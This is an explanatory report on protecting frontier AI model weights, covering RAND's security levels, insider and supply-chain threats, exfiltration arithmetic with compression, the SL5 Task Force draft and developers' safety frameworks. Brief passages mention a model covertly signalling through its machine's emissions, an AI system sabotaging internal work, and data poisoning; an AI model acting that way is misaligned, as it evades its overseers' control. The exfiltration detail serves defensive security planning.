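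Screening is even less useful against employees who don't know whom they are helping. RAND describes how a recruiter can pretend to be anyone and adapt the story to the target's beliefs. An employee who thinks AI companies should be more open may hear that a leak would serve transparency. Another employee may accept payment to try out a new product, without realising that it gives the recruiter access. A recruiter can also ask for a small favour, then reveal that it was a serious offence and threaten to report the employee unless the favours continue.

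Even governments with long experience of vetting fail to catch some spies. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders. The restricted interface is more important because vetting can fail, since it limits the damage insiders can do without anyone having to guess which of them are dishonest.

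### Suppliers and hired attackers

Criminals who can't get through the developer's defences may try a supplier's. SL3 requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be about as secure as the developer. The developer must also keep an inventory of all its software and monitor every device on the network, including printers and thermostats. RAND includes air conditioners too, and cites an attack on the American retailer Target that involved remotely accessible heating and cooling systems.

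These checks can stop a careless supplier from becoming an easy way in, but a supplier may still be hacked after it passes a review. AI software is particularly hard to check because it relies on many components from other people. In December 2022, someone compromised a component used by PyTorch, a popular program for building AI models. RAND thinks popular AI software would probably fail the stricter review it recommends for SL4.

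Red-teaming, in which the developer hires people to attack its own systems, can find weaknesses that other measures have missed. For SL3, RAND wants an elite outside team with substantial funding, the system's design and code, and employee credentials, so that it can imitate an insider as well as a hacker. Other testers check the locks and guards. A successful attack reveals a weakness the developer can fix, but a failed one is harder to interpret, because a real gang might have had more time or a zero-day that the testers lacked.

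The developer must also maintain two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. If both layers relied on the same software, a gang with a single zero-day could get through both. The red team tests the layers separately, and RAND counts a failure of either as a failure of the whole system, so that a company can't excuse a hole in one layer by pointing to the other.

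RAND says these measures require a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, so a company with 4,000 employees would need 200. At least one member should have practical experience of carrying out or defending against hacking at the level of a capable state.

### How many people should have access?

Some experts told RAND that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. A simple calculation could support their view. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or losing control of an account to someone who does. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 2% with 20 people, about 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, but for any small risk per person, the total risk at first grows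 almost in proportion to the number of people.

Limiting access is difficult because improving models is the company's business, and many of its researchers need to work with them. The Financial Times story on OpenAI and Anthropic raised the same difficulty. According to The Free Press Journal, restricting employees' access could slow model development. If very few people have access, it might also be harder to find an attentive second person for every approval.

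RAND's compromise is to set different limits for different kinds of access.

| Kind of access | Who may have it under SL3 |
|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | The public, indirectly |
| Fine-tuning through a restricted interface | Trusted researchers, with no fixed number |
| Running any code on a server with an output-rate limit | At most 100 people |
| Working freely with the weights on an isolated network | At most 50 people |
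| Making copies of the weights | At most 20 people |

The most dangerous permission goes to about as few people as the strictest experts want, while far more people can still do research. RAND says that restricted interfaces can significantly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. Giving another researcher access through an interface adds little risk of theft if the interface really prevents copying. But if it leaks, hundreds of people can steal the weights while the company believes that only 20 can. The experts who wanted very few people to have access would then have been right, so the case for wider access depends on how well the company has built and tested the interface.

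### RAND's standard of August 2026

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) goes further than the 2024 benchmark by proposing a standardised set of 262 controls (individual safeguards or procedures) against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted them from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue that US federal agencies use to secure their systems.

The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. These probably include nearly everything a gang or an insider could realistically try, since the 2024 list had 38 vectors and RAND considered eight of them likely infeasible for anyone below OC4. RAND designed the controls for companies to introduce step by step within six to 12 months.

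The count of 262 controls is a poor measure of the work involved, because controls vary greatly in size. NIST's catalogue counts an entire insider-threat programme as one control and the time stamps in a log as another. Using this catalogue does make the standard easier to check, because security staff and auditors have long experience with it.

NIST is also adapting the catalogue to AI in a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, which covers model weights among other components. Developers may therefore end up with two versions of the same controls.

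A company can't introduce every measure at once, and the experts behind the 2024 benchmark offered limited help with the order, since they agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which mattered most. RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next, because costs rise steeply. But a company that has to move up several levels within a few years should start the slowest measures early. These may well include restricted interfaces, since researchers would have to give up or rebuild tools they use every day.

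In May 2024, RAND named seven priorities:

- keeping all copies in a few monitored systems
- reducing the number of people with access
- hardening the interfaces
- hiring outside red teams
- building several layers of defence
- running insider-threat programmes
- adopting confidential computing

RAND said that none of these changes was in wide use but that companies could make all of them within a year. The Free Press Journal reports that in December 2026, Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that Anthropic and OpenAI were "not even fully" at SL3. If she is right, either RAND was too optimistic about how quickly companies could make these changes, or the companies prioritized other work.

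## What would it take to keep out the most capable states?

The restricted interface that keeps researchers from reading the weights at SL3 runs on an operating system, which depends on firmware, the low-level software inside chips and circuit boards. An attacker who controls the operating system or the firmware can bypass the interface and read the weights from the machine's memory. A criminal gang might have one zero-day that gives it that control, but a leading state may have dozens.

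RAND gives market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, so a standard state operation with $10 million could afford several. States also have sources that criminals lack. For example, Chinese law requires people who discover a software flaw to report it to the state before telling the maker. Zero-days also tend to stay usable for years. An earlier RAND study found that outsiders took a median of five years to detect a flaw that someone was keeping secret.

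At SL4, the developer therefore stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware wherever a failure would expose the weights, and builds the most important limits into simple physical devices. A remote attacker may be able to rewrite a firewall's rules, but can't make a low-capacity cable carry more data. At SL5, the weights are almost completely cut off from outside networks. The table compares RAND's main requirements.

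| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Location of the weights** | A few centrally managed places | Physically separate setups with a few defined connections | A network with no outside connections, or sealed modules made for the purpose |
| **Data leaving** | Limits on some interfaces | Hardware limit on all connections, about 5% of the weights' size per year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, with approval by several people |
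| **Hardware** | From reputable suppliers | Code inside it audited | Made in-house or recommended by highly reliable sources |
| **Independent layers** | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| **Security team** | At least 24 people or 5% of staff | About 100 people or more | Also a dedicated team searching for zero-days |

The extra layers are there because the attacker has so many zero-days. If a state has an even chance of beating any one layer, and the layers are independent, it gets through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time. But if all eight run on the same make of chip, or one administrator can switch them all off, a single flaw in the chip or a bribe to that administrator may be enough to defeat all eight.

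A developer can also wrongly believe a system is isolated, as Anthropic did when its test environment turned out to have internet access. SL4 therefore includes software that sits next to the weights and keeps trying to copy itself to an address on the internet. If it ever succeeds, the developer knows the system is not isolated.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing relies on a sealed part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment. RAND's version for SL4 works like this:

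1. The sealed environment generates the encryption key and never releases it.
2. It runs only programs that the developer has audited and signed in advance.
3. An approved program decrypts the weights inside the environment and runs the model.
4. Only the model's answer comes out.

Someone who has stolen an administrator's password would then see only encrypted data, even with full control of the server. But the developer has to trust the chip's maker and its own audit of the approved programs. It also has to keep people away from the chip, because the versions of this technology available for AI chips in 2024 did not protect against physical tampering.

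In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Neither was among the six priorities they considered most cost-effective, perhaps because new hardware is expensive to develop.

The module would be a larger version of the hardware security module, a sealed device that uses a secret key but can't output it. The organisations that vouch for secure websites keep their keys in such devices. RAND's version would hold the weights, answer questions and allow limited fine-tuning, but have no function for reading the weights out. RAND considers this far more robust than its other proposals because nobody, however senior, could access the weights except through these functions.

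The comparison with keys makes protecting weights look somewhat easier than it is. A key is tiny and one small device can use it, but a frontier model needs many chips that exchange data at very high speed. In 2024, RAND knew of no working module for weights. It left open how modules would share weights during training and how a company could quickly add more when demand rises.

### How fast could the weights leave?

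An output-rate limit is easier to evaluate because the protection it gives is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Take a model of 2 terabytes, a round number chosen for illustration. This is 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. At 10 megabits per second, which is slow even for home broadband, copying it takes

1.6 × 10^13 bits ÷ 10^7 bits per second = 1.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 18.5 days.

If the thief can compress the file sixteenfold, the time falls to 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours. A security team that needs a week to notice the theft would interrupt the uncompressed copy, but the compressed one would already be finished.

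The factor of sixteen comes from Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Companies usually compress a model only two- to fourfold, because it still has to run quickly. A thief can compress it further, because the stolen file can be repaired before use. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model of 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, individual weights) to 1.15 bits per parameter. They then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its original training used, and its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was 1.6% lower than before compression.

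Models commonly use 16 bits per parameter, so the compression factor in this test was about 14. Brown and colleagues think larger models may compress further, perhaps a hundredfold or more. For the largest model they examined, their evidence is that the compressed numbers stayed close to the originals, which is weaker than showing that a restored model works well. Compression would also save less if the 2-terabyte file is already compressed.

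Compression also makes a theft harder to detect because the transfer takes less time. Brown and colleagues assume that the defenders have a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, so the thief stays hidden for *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 5%, the thief has a 39% chance of staying hidden for 18.5 days and a 94% chance for 28 hours.

RAND's SL4 limit of 5% a year is much stricter than 10 megabits per second. For a 2-terabyte model, it allows 100 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 25 kilobits per second. Copying the whole file at that rate would take 20 years, but compressing it sixteenfold would reduce this to 15 months, and compressing it a hundredfold would reduce it to about ten weeks. RAND partly anticipated compression, advising developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file. A developer should base the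 limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.

SL5's limit of 50 gigabytes a month looks loose by comparison, since a copy of the weights compressed sixteenfold is only 125 gigabytes. But these transfers are supposed to be rare, and several people have to review and approve each one, so the protection depends at least as much on how carefully they review as on the limit itself.

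The same arithmetic may explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about output-rate limits. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A limit of 100 gigabytes a year would cover about 9,000 such users. That is plenty for a research team but far too little for a public service with millions of customers, especially if they also want images or video. The developer could run more protected copies, each with its own limit, but every copy would increase the total data that can leave.

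Brown and colleagues also studied three defences that change the model or the system around it. One makes the weights harder to compress, and another keeps altering the system so that the weights are harder to find. They favour the third, a forensic watermark hidden in the weights that identifies a stolen copy. It is cheap and fairly hard to remove, but it doesn't prevent the theft. The developer also has to examine the stolen copy to find the watermark, which an intelligence service that keeps the model on its own closed network is unlikely to allow.

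### Buildings and suppliers

A limit on the network does not stop someone who carries a disk out of the building or listens from outside. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and someone with a receiver nearby can sometimes reconstruct data from them. Governments call both this problem and the protection against it TEMPEST.

At SL4, the precautions are simple. Machines that hold weights must not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window, or stand near a thin wall with strangers on the other side. At SL5, protection must be equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence, which it keeps in specially built secure rooms called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities).

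The SL5 Task Force's 2026 draft standard for AI data centres describes "Red Zones" whose walls, floors and ceilings form one continuous shell, with soundproofing and radio shielding. They have no windows unless safety rules require them. Equipment on the power supply prevents anyone who measures the current from learning what the computers are doing. Staff enter through two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

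Inside, the racks that process protected models have their own shielding, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The Task Force is concerned about spies outside, and also that the model itself might learn to send messages by varying its machine's emissions.

A chip that arrives with a backdoor in it would defeat all of these protections. At SL4, developers must audit the code inside all their hardware. RAND said that network cards and GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) were a particularly large gap. SL5 allows only hardware that the developer makes itself or that highly reliable sources, such as national security agencies, recommend after continuous vetting.

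A developer can't easily switch to a safer supplier. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, and say intense demand has shortened its innovation cycles. They count firmware tampering among the most serious threats to an AI data centre, because malicious firmware can survive when staff reinstall the operating system or replace the disk. One of their remedies is a hardware root of trust, an unchangeable component that checks the software before it runs.

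Guo and Tomlinson's analysis, NIST draft SP 800-239, was open for comment from 27 July to 25 September 2026. It covers the computing environment and leaves the building, staff, power and cooling to separate work. It recommends confidential computing and mentions output-rate limits for some high-security sites, but it doesn't set security levels that a developer could claim to meet. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres still lack established security standards.

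### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The Task Force's draft is more specific because it addresses a particular threat, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states (OC5). The Task Force assumes that such a state may also attack through the data a model reads, for example by hiding malicious instructions in training text or code. Under the draft, all outside data therefore stays in a separate staging area until software has screened it, and people review whatever the software flags.

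The draft has 43 controls in ten families:

- access control
- configuration management
- identification and authentication
- physical protection
- programme management
- personnel security
- acquisition
- supply chain
- communications protection
- system integrity

Almost half of the draft's controls cover communications protection (11) or the supply chain (nine). The draft has far fewer controls than the 262 in RAND's SL3 standard because it covers only the measures that need years of preparation. The Task Force plans to build the complete version on the US Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information.

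The main idea is to put a small, tightly restricted network inside a larger closed one. The larger SL5 network has no connection to the outside world, but it can link several buildings. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and every machine that needs direct access to them. Hardware limits how fast data can flow from an enclave into the rest of the network. Only code that staff have tested and signed can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively.

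Outside the enclaves, researchers or an AI model working for them can run experimental code in confined environments without a full human review, because a mistake in an experiment can't directly expose the weights. The Task Force hopes this will keep research fast. To use less of the enclave's limited output, the developer can summarise results before they leave or remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

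One of the rules conflicts with how companies now train large models. Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Large transfers between them must travel on encrypted disks. But Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables to train one model almost in real time. The draft would forbid such a connection, even for a company that needs several sites to train its largest model. The Task Force lists training across several sites as an open question.

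Other questions are also open:

- whether chips with the necessary security features will be available in time
- how to recognise malicious data reliably, which nobody can yet do against a sophisticated attacker
- how low to set the output-rate limits
- whether enclaves need their own rack, room or building
- how to screen foreign staff, and how far state laws such as California's allow employers to monitor people
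- whether a company can credibly certify its own secure buildings

The question about malicious data seems the hardest, because the Task Force says the answer depends on research breakthroughs. The other questions depend more on money, negotiation or testing.

### What has to start years ahead

The Task Force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It chose its 43 controls because a developer can't add them quickly in an emergency.

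The draft requires AI chips that keep their memory hidden from the server around them, encrypt what they send to each other and reject unsigned code. Designers have to include these features before they send the final design to the factory, so a developer has to tell chip makers what it needs while they are still designing the chips. If it discovers the need after buying chips, it must wait for a new generation.

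A continuous shielded shell is also much easier to include in the plans for a new data centre than to fit around thousands of running machines. The need for secure surroundings may affect which site the company buys. Vetting staff takes time too, because the draft sorts all positions into five sensitivity levels and requires background checks for each. The Task Force admits that private checks are limited and that companies may need the government's help to vet people adequately.

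The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* sets out a plan for American developers to prepare for SL5 without necessarily activating it, so that they could activate it within three to six months of deciding to. This is plausible only if the shielded buildings and special chips are already in place. A developer would have to pay for them years in advance, without knowing whether it would ever need them.

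The preparations may also come too late. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5 on the current path. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Task Force co-lead Thiergart (2025) said the work should happen within one to two years and was already about three years late.

### The cost to research

RAND says that SL4 requires significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels, but it gives no figure for the slowdown. At SL4, employees leave their phones outside, use computers with very limited functions and may have to do without popular AI software that fails the security review. The security team can veto product decisions, even commercially important ones.

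At SL5, nobody may work alone with the weights, and most work with them has to take place on site. Engineers may not connect outside devices to diagnose a fault. Anyone who loses a key permanently loses the data it protects, because the system deliberately has no recovery mechanism.

Even routine maintenance becomes slow. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Under the Task Force's draft, an outside technician repairing a machine in a Red Zone would need a constant escort with the highest clearance, who would have to log everything the technician did.

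Thiergart doubts that companies can simply copy the government's methods. She considers security clearances too slow for the industry and thinks extreme compartmentalisation would have "prohibitive productivity costs". Many technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert.

The weight enclave is meant to limit this slowdown to work that needs the weights. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that this is a fifth of a team's work and the rules make it take three times as long. The whole project then takes 40% longer, whereas it would take three times as long if the rules applied to everything. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on how much work researchers can do outside the enclave. Interpretability research, for example, would mostly have to stay inside because it examines the weights directly.

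Serving customers under SL5 is another problem. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a company could still run models for users at that level. The Task Force's draft allows no publicly accessible systems on the protected network, which, taken literally, rules out selling access to those models over the internet. RAND's sealed module would allow such sales, but someone has to build one first. Until then, a developer could keep its most dangerous model at SL5 for internal use and sell access to weaker ones, but it would give up revenue from its best product.

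### Is SL5 possible?

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It meant that a company couldn't use products already on the market to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, not that SL5 was impossible in principle. RAND deliberately left out measures that needed novel research or might never work, so the remaining obstacles should mostly be engineering, cost and time.

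The National Security Agency and the CIA have secure buildings, clearances and long experience, yet both have lost some of their most valuable secrets. This gives some support to the experts who thought that nothing would significantly hinder an OC5 operation. RAND reports that Chinese hackers obtained and used one of the NSA's hacking tools at least four years before its public discovery. It also cites the 2017 leak of the CIA's hacking tools.

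But hacking tools are harder to protect than weights in one respect. They are small, and an agency has to use them on other people's computers, where someone may capture them. Weights take up terabytes and can stay in one place. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, used at least four zero-days and reached machines that were not connected to the internet, but it didn't have to bring terabytes of data back out.

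The opposite view, that the SL3 measures are enough, is harder to believe. SL3 has only two independent layers, while a leading state may have dozens of zero-days, and it leaves the code inside most hardware unaudited. The experts who held this view may have meant that the additional measures would achieve little for their cost, which is more reasonable and could be true of some of the measures.

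Protection can be worthwhile even if it fails against the most determined attacker. Thiergart doesn't promise that SL5 would keep every state out, but she is sure that developers can make an attack much more expensive. If SL4 stops most of a state's standard operations, the state has to decide whether the weights are worth one of its few top-priority operations.

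## What have AI developers promised to protect, and against whom?

The large AI companies have mostly promised to build the strongest protections once they have a model that needs them, rather than now. Such a promise is usually called an if-then commitment, a term that appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company has to introduce stricter safeguards, including some against the theft of the model's weights.

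METR, a research organisation, first proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies. METR counted 12 published policies by December 2025, and 11 of them included measures to protect model weights.

The "if" part of an if-then commitment needs a testable threshold. The "then" part needs a definite level of protection and a consequence for the company if that protection isn't ready. A company that leaves any of these vague can keep its promise without protecting much.

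### From a threshold to a security level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the steps in most detail. The company tests a new model for dangerous abilities before first releasing it outside the company. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each capability threshold. When a model reaches the alert, staff estimate how close it is to the real threshold and draw up a response plan. Each capability threshold comes with a recommended security level for the weights:

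- **Security Level 2+** for a model that gives serious help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- **Security Level 3** for a model whose use has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past
- **Security Level 4** for a model that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost

A model that could help someone make a biological weapon gets less protection than one that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from help with weapons have few resources, so they probably couldn't steal the weights. It concedes that states might want a model that is good at hacking, but it expects defenders to use AI too, and thinks the benefits of stricter security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. Theft of a model that automates AI research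 is worse, because a thief with enough computing power could soon build something far more dangerous.

The argument about weapons depends on the thief and the user being the same actor. A state could steal the weights and then lose them to someone else, as the NSA lost one of its hacking tools. Security Level 2+ isn't designed to stop the state's initial theft.

### The policies side by side

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds, High and Critical. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how OpenAI meets new legal requirements, sets out the security measures. Meta announced the second version of its policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic's current policy is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Microsoft's is its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

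The details below on Microsoft, Amazon and xAI come from METR's checklist, which shows whether a policy contains a certain kind of promise but not how strict it is. METR made its comparison before Microsoft published the 2026 edition of its policy.

| Company and document | Trigger | Protection, and against whom | If protection falls short | Outside check | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
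| **Anthropic**, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, July 2026 | Help with known or new chemical or biological weapons; AI able to sabotage important work; automated AI research | At least ASL-3 protections for the weapons thresholds; research into security against the best-resourced attackers for automated research | Delay, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all close rivals are well protected | Outside review of heavily redacted reports on the most capable models; roughly yearly check of procedures | Stricter levels (about SL4) are recommendations to the whole industry |
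| **OpenAI**, *Preparedness Framework* 2, April 2025, and *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Encryption, approval by several people, rate limits, monitoring, staff screening; no class of outside attacker named | No release; at Critical, safeguards are also due during development | Security certification, audits and outside testers | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them |
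| **Google DeepMind**, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1, April 2026 | Serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; faster or automated AI research | Level 2+ against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups; Levels 3 and 4 follow RAND's goals | Risk not acceptable for further development or release | Outside experts where appropriate | Security may count as adequate if it matches that of similar models |
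| **Meta**, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* 2, April 2026 | Substantial contribution to a catastrophe through chemistry and biology, hacking or loss of control | Measures set by the model's risk rating; reports cover external and internal threats | No development or release until safeguards are ready | Published reports with an overview of weight security | May publish weights if it accepts the remaining risk |
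| **Microsoft**, *Frontier Governance Framework*, February 2026 | Risk rating for weapons, hacking or autonomy | Measures against unauthorised access to weights | Halt to release or development | External oversight intended | Policy open to revision |
| **Amazon**, *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, as of December 2025 | Critical threshold for weapons, hacking or automated AI research | Measures against unauthorised access to weights | Halt to release | External oversight intended | Policy open to revision |
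| **xAI**, *Risk Management Framework*, as of December 2025 | Numerical thresholds for malicious use and loss of control | Measures against unauthorised access to weights | Halt to release | External oversight intended | Policy open to revision |

The other four companies can also revise their policies. Even a policy that looks precise can be loosely worded. xAI's policy, for example, includes numerical thresholds, but the passage METR quotes describes them as ones xAI "may utilize".

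OpenAI's list includes some measures that RAND asks for at SL3, such as approval by several people and limits on access through interfaces. But OpenAI doesn't specify how strict they are, and the list is the same for every level of capability. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter critical of AI companies' safety plans, similarly complained that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* didn't specify which attackers its High security standard should stop. If criminals or a foreign state stole the weights, nobody could say for certain whether OpenAI had broken its promise. The outside audits don't settle this, because their standards (ISO 27001 and SOC 2) concern a company's security management in general and don't rate how well it would withstand an intelligence service.

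Anthropic separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for automated AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. Anthropic thinks developers at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even people backed by top-tier states couldn't use stolen weights to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It also wants protection against insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

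Anthropic itself promises "moonshot" research projects on security and a system that logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for threats. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that the projects had started. The research is useful preparation, but promising it doesn't commit the company to stopping an attacker, because it could complete every project and find that none works well enough.

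### Why ASL-3 is not SL3

The labels ASL-3 and SL3 look almost the same, and both describe protection that is well above average but short of stopping a determined state. RAND's SL3 should stop cybercrime gangs and insiders. The ASL-3 Security Standard, as AI Lab Watch quotes it, should protect against most attackers, but leaves out three groups:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic
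- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using zero-days
- insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights

The first exclusion doesn't make ASL-3 weaker than SL3, since SL3 isn't meant to stop intelligence services either. The important difference is in how insiders are treated. Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It then extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them.

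Anthropic justifies this by pointing to the two dangers that ASL-3 is meant to prevent. The first is that many people use an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets any user past the model's safeguards, than through theft. It also argues that because few employees could steal the weights, they don't change the overall risk much. The second is that an AI system sabotages work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

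The first argument is weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because then anyone with suitable computers can run the model without safeguards. AI Lab Watch objects that the exclusion probably covers many employees, and that outsiders can gain an employee's access by hacking their account.

Anthropic's ASL-3 is closer to RAND's SL3 in its security measures than in what it promises. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of security controls it planned for ASL-3. The list included tools that let researchers work without direct access to the weights, temporary access that another employee has to approve, decoy weights, and an insider-threat programme. RAND recommends nearly all of these for SL3. A company can therefore adopt many of the SL3 measures without promising that they will stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

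Anthropic's current policy makes the comparison harder. The company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but describes the security part only as "a number of noteworthy security controls" and doesn't repeat which attackers those controls should stop.

The label "critical" is also easy to confuse, because its meaning depends on the developer. In OpenAI's policy, Critical is the higher of two thresholds, and OpenAI had not yet assigned a model to it when it wrote the policy. Google DeepMind calls all its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the one for weapons is closer to OpenAI's High threshold.

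### Recommendations and escape clauses

Google DeepMind's security levels are recommendations for the whole field. The company can accept a model's risk without reaching the recommended level if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models.

Suppose three developers have models that call for SL3, but all three are at SL2. If each compares itself with the other two, each can conclude that its security is adequate, and none has to improve. Google DeepMind's policy allows this conclusion, though it doesn't require it.

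Google DeepMind justifies the exception by saying that strict security has limited benefit for society unless all developers adopt it. This is reasonable when several companies have equally dangerous models, because a thief will go to the least protected one and extra spending by the others achieves little. But if one company is well ahead, it has the only model worth stealing, so its own security matters a great deal.

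Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors are well protected and it is not. If even one of them is careless, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause, whereas its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic explains that if careful developers stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

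OpenAI's exception is narrower. According to the text that AI Lab Watch quotes, it applies only if OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another company released or developed a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI can then adjust its own safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain better protected than the other company. The last condition prevents the mutual excuse in the example above, although a company only slightly better protected than a careless rival may still be easy to steal from.

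### Would the protection arrive in time?

AI Lab Watch argues that the companies' plans are inadequate even if the companies carry them out. It was writing about earlier versions of the policies, which it thought amounted to only SL3 or SL4 for very powerful AI. If a state can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, it can use the model to catch up. The developer then can't slow down to make its next models safe without risking that the state overtakes it.

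The newer policies don't resolve this objection. The highest level that Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention is still roughly SL4, and OpenAI doesn't use RAND's levels. Anthropic's recommendation is also inconsistent, because it is for protection against top-tier states, but SL4 is meant to stop only most of their standard operations. A state would probably consider a model that can replace a leading company's entire research staff worth a top-priority operation, which SL5 is meant to defend against.

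The criticism is also about timing. AI Lab Watch doesn't think developers need SL5 yet, but it wants them to prepare for it years ahead, as does the SL5 Task Force. It quotes a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI will probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields by 2027. The Task Force's target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029.

An if-then commitment works badly when the protection takes a long time to build. If the protection takes 24 months and the company gets six months' warning that a model will cross the threshold, the company must either pause for 18 months or continue without it. To avoid this, the company would have to start building the protection before the warning.

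Some of the thresholds give no warning. Google DeepMind's threshold for Level 3 applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development, so the model must have been valuable to thieves for some time before it qualifies. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical ability in AI self-improvement is that progress has run at five times its 2024 pace for several months. (The other, a superhuman AI researcher, could be met earlier.) Google DeepMind's alert thresholds help only a little, because the company sets them "marginally earlier" than the actual thresholds. It may also wait until a model reaches a threshold before deciding exactly which measures to use.

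Developers mainly say that security should rise with the risk. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its policy as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity". A company that adopts strict security years too early pays for protection it doesn't need while its competitors move ahead. Developers don't always wait for proof that a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed one when it couldn't rule this out, and it says it added security controls in June 2025 as its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

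This is a good answer for measures that a company can add within months, such as better monitoring or fewer people with access, but a poor one for the special chips and shielded buildings that SL5 requires. Still, even AI Lab Watch accepts part of the developers' case. It expects AI to speed up some security work, and suggests that companies concentrate for now on the work that AI won't speed up much. It also agrees that a company that adopted SL5 on its own would become less competitive, and concludes that developers need to coordinate.

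AI Lab Watch proposed making coordination easier by having companies publish what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and admit when they fall short of it. Anthropic's current policy comes close to this, with both the level of security Anthropic recommends and the plan it can commit to alone. Anthropic also promises to discuss in its regular risk reports whether it meets the recommendations. A government can at least see the gap between the recommendations and the plan, and ask what it would take to close it.

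OpenAI has already faced a threshold before its safeguards were ready. Its current *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, left the safeguards for Critical models for later, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might be Critical in hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of a certain type while it tightened network access and permissions and prepared a new version of the policy. The pause counts in OpenAI's favour, but tightening permissions takes far less time than building SL5 would.

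## Have the promises been weakened over time?

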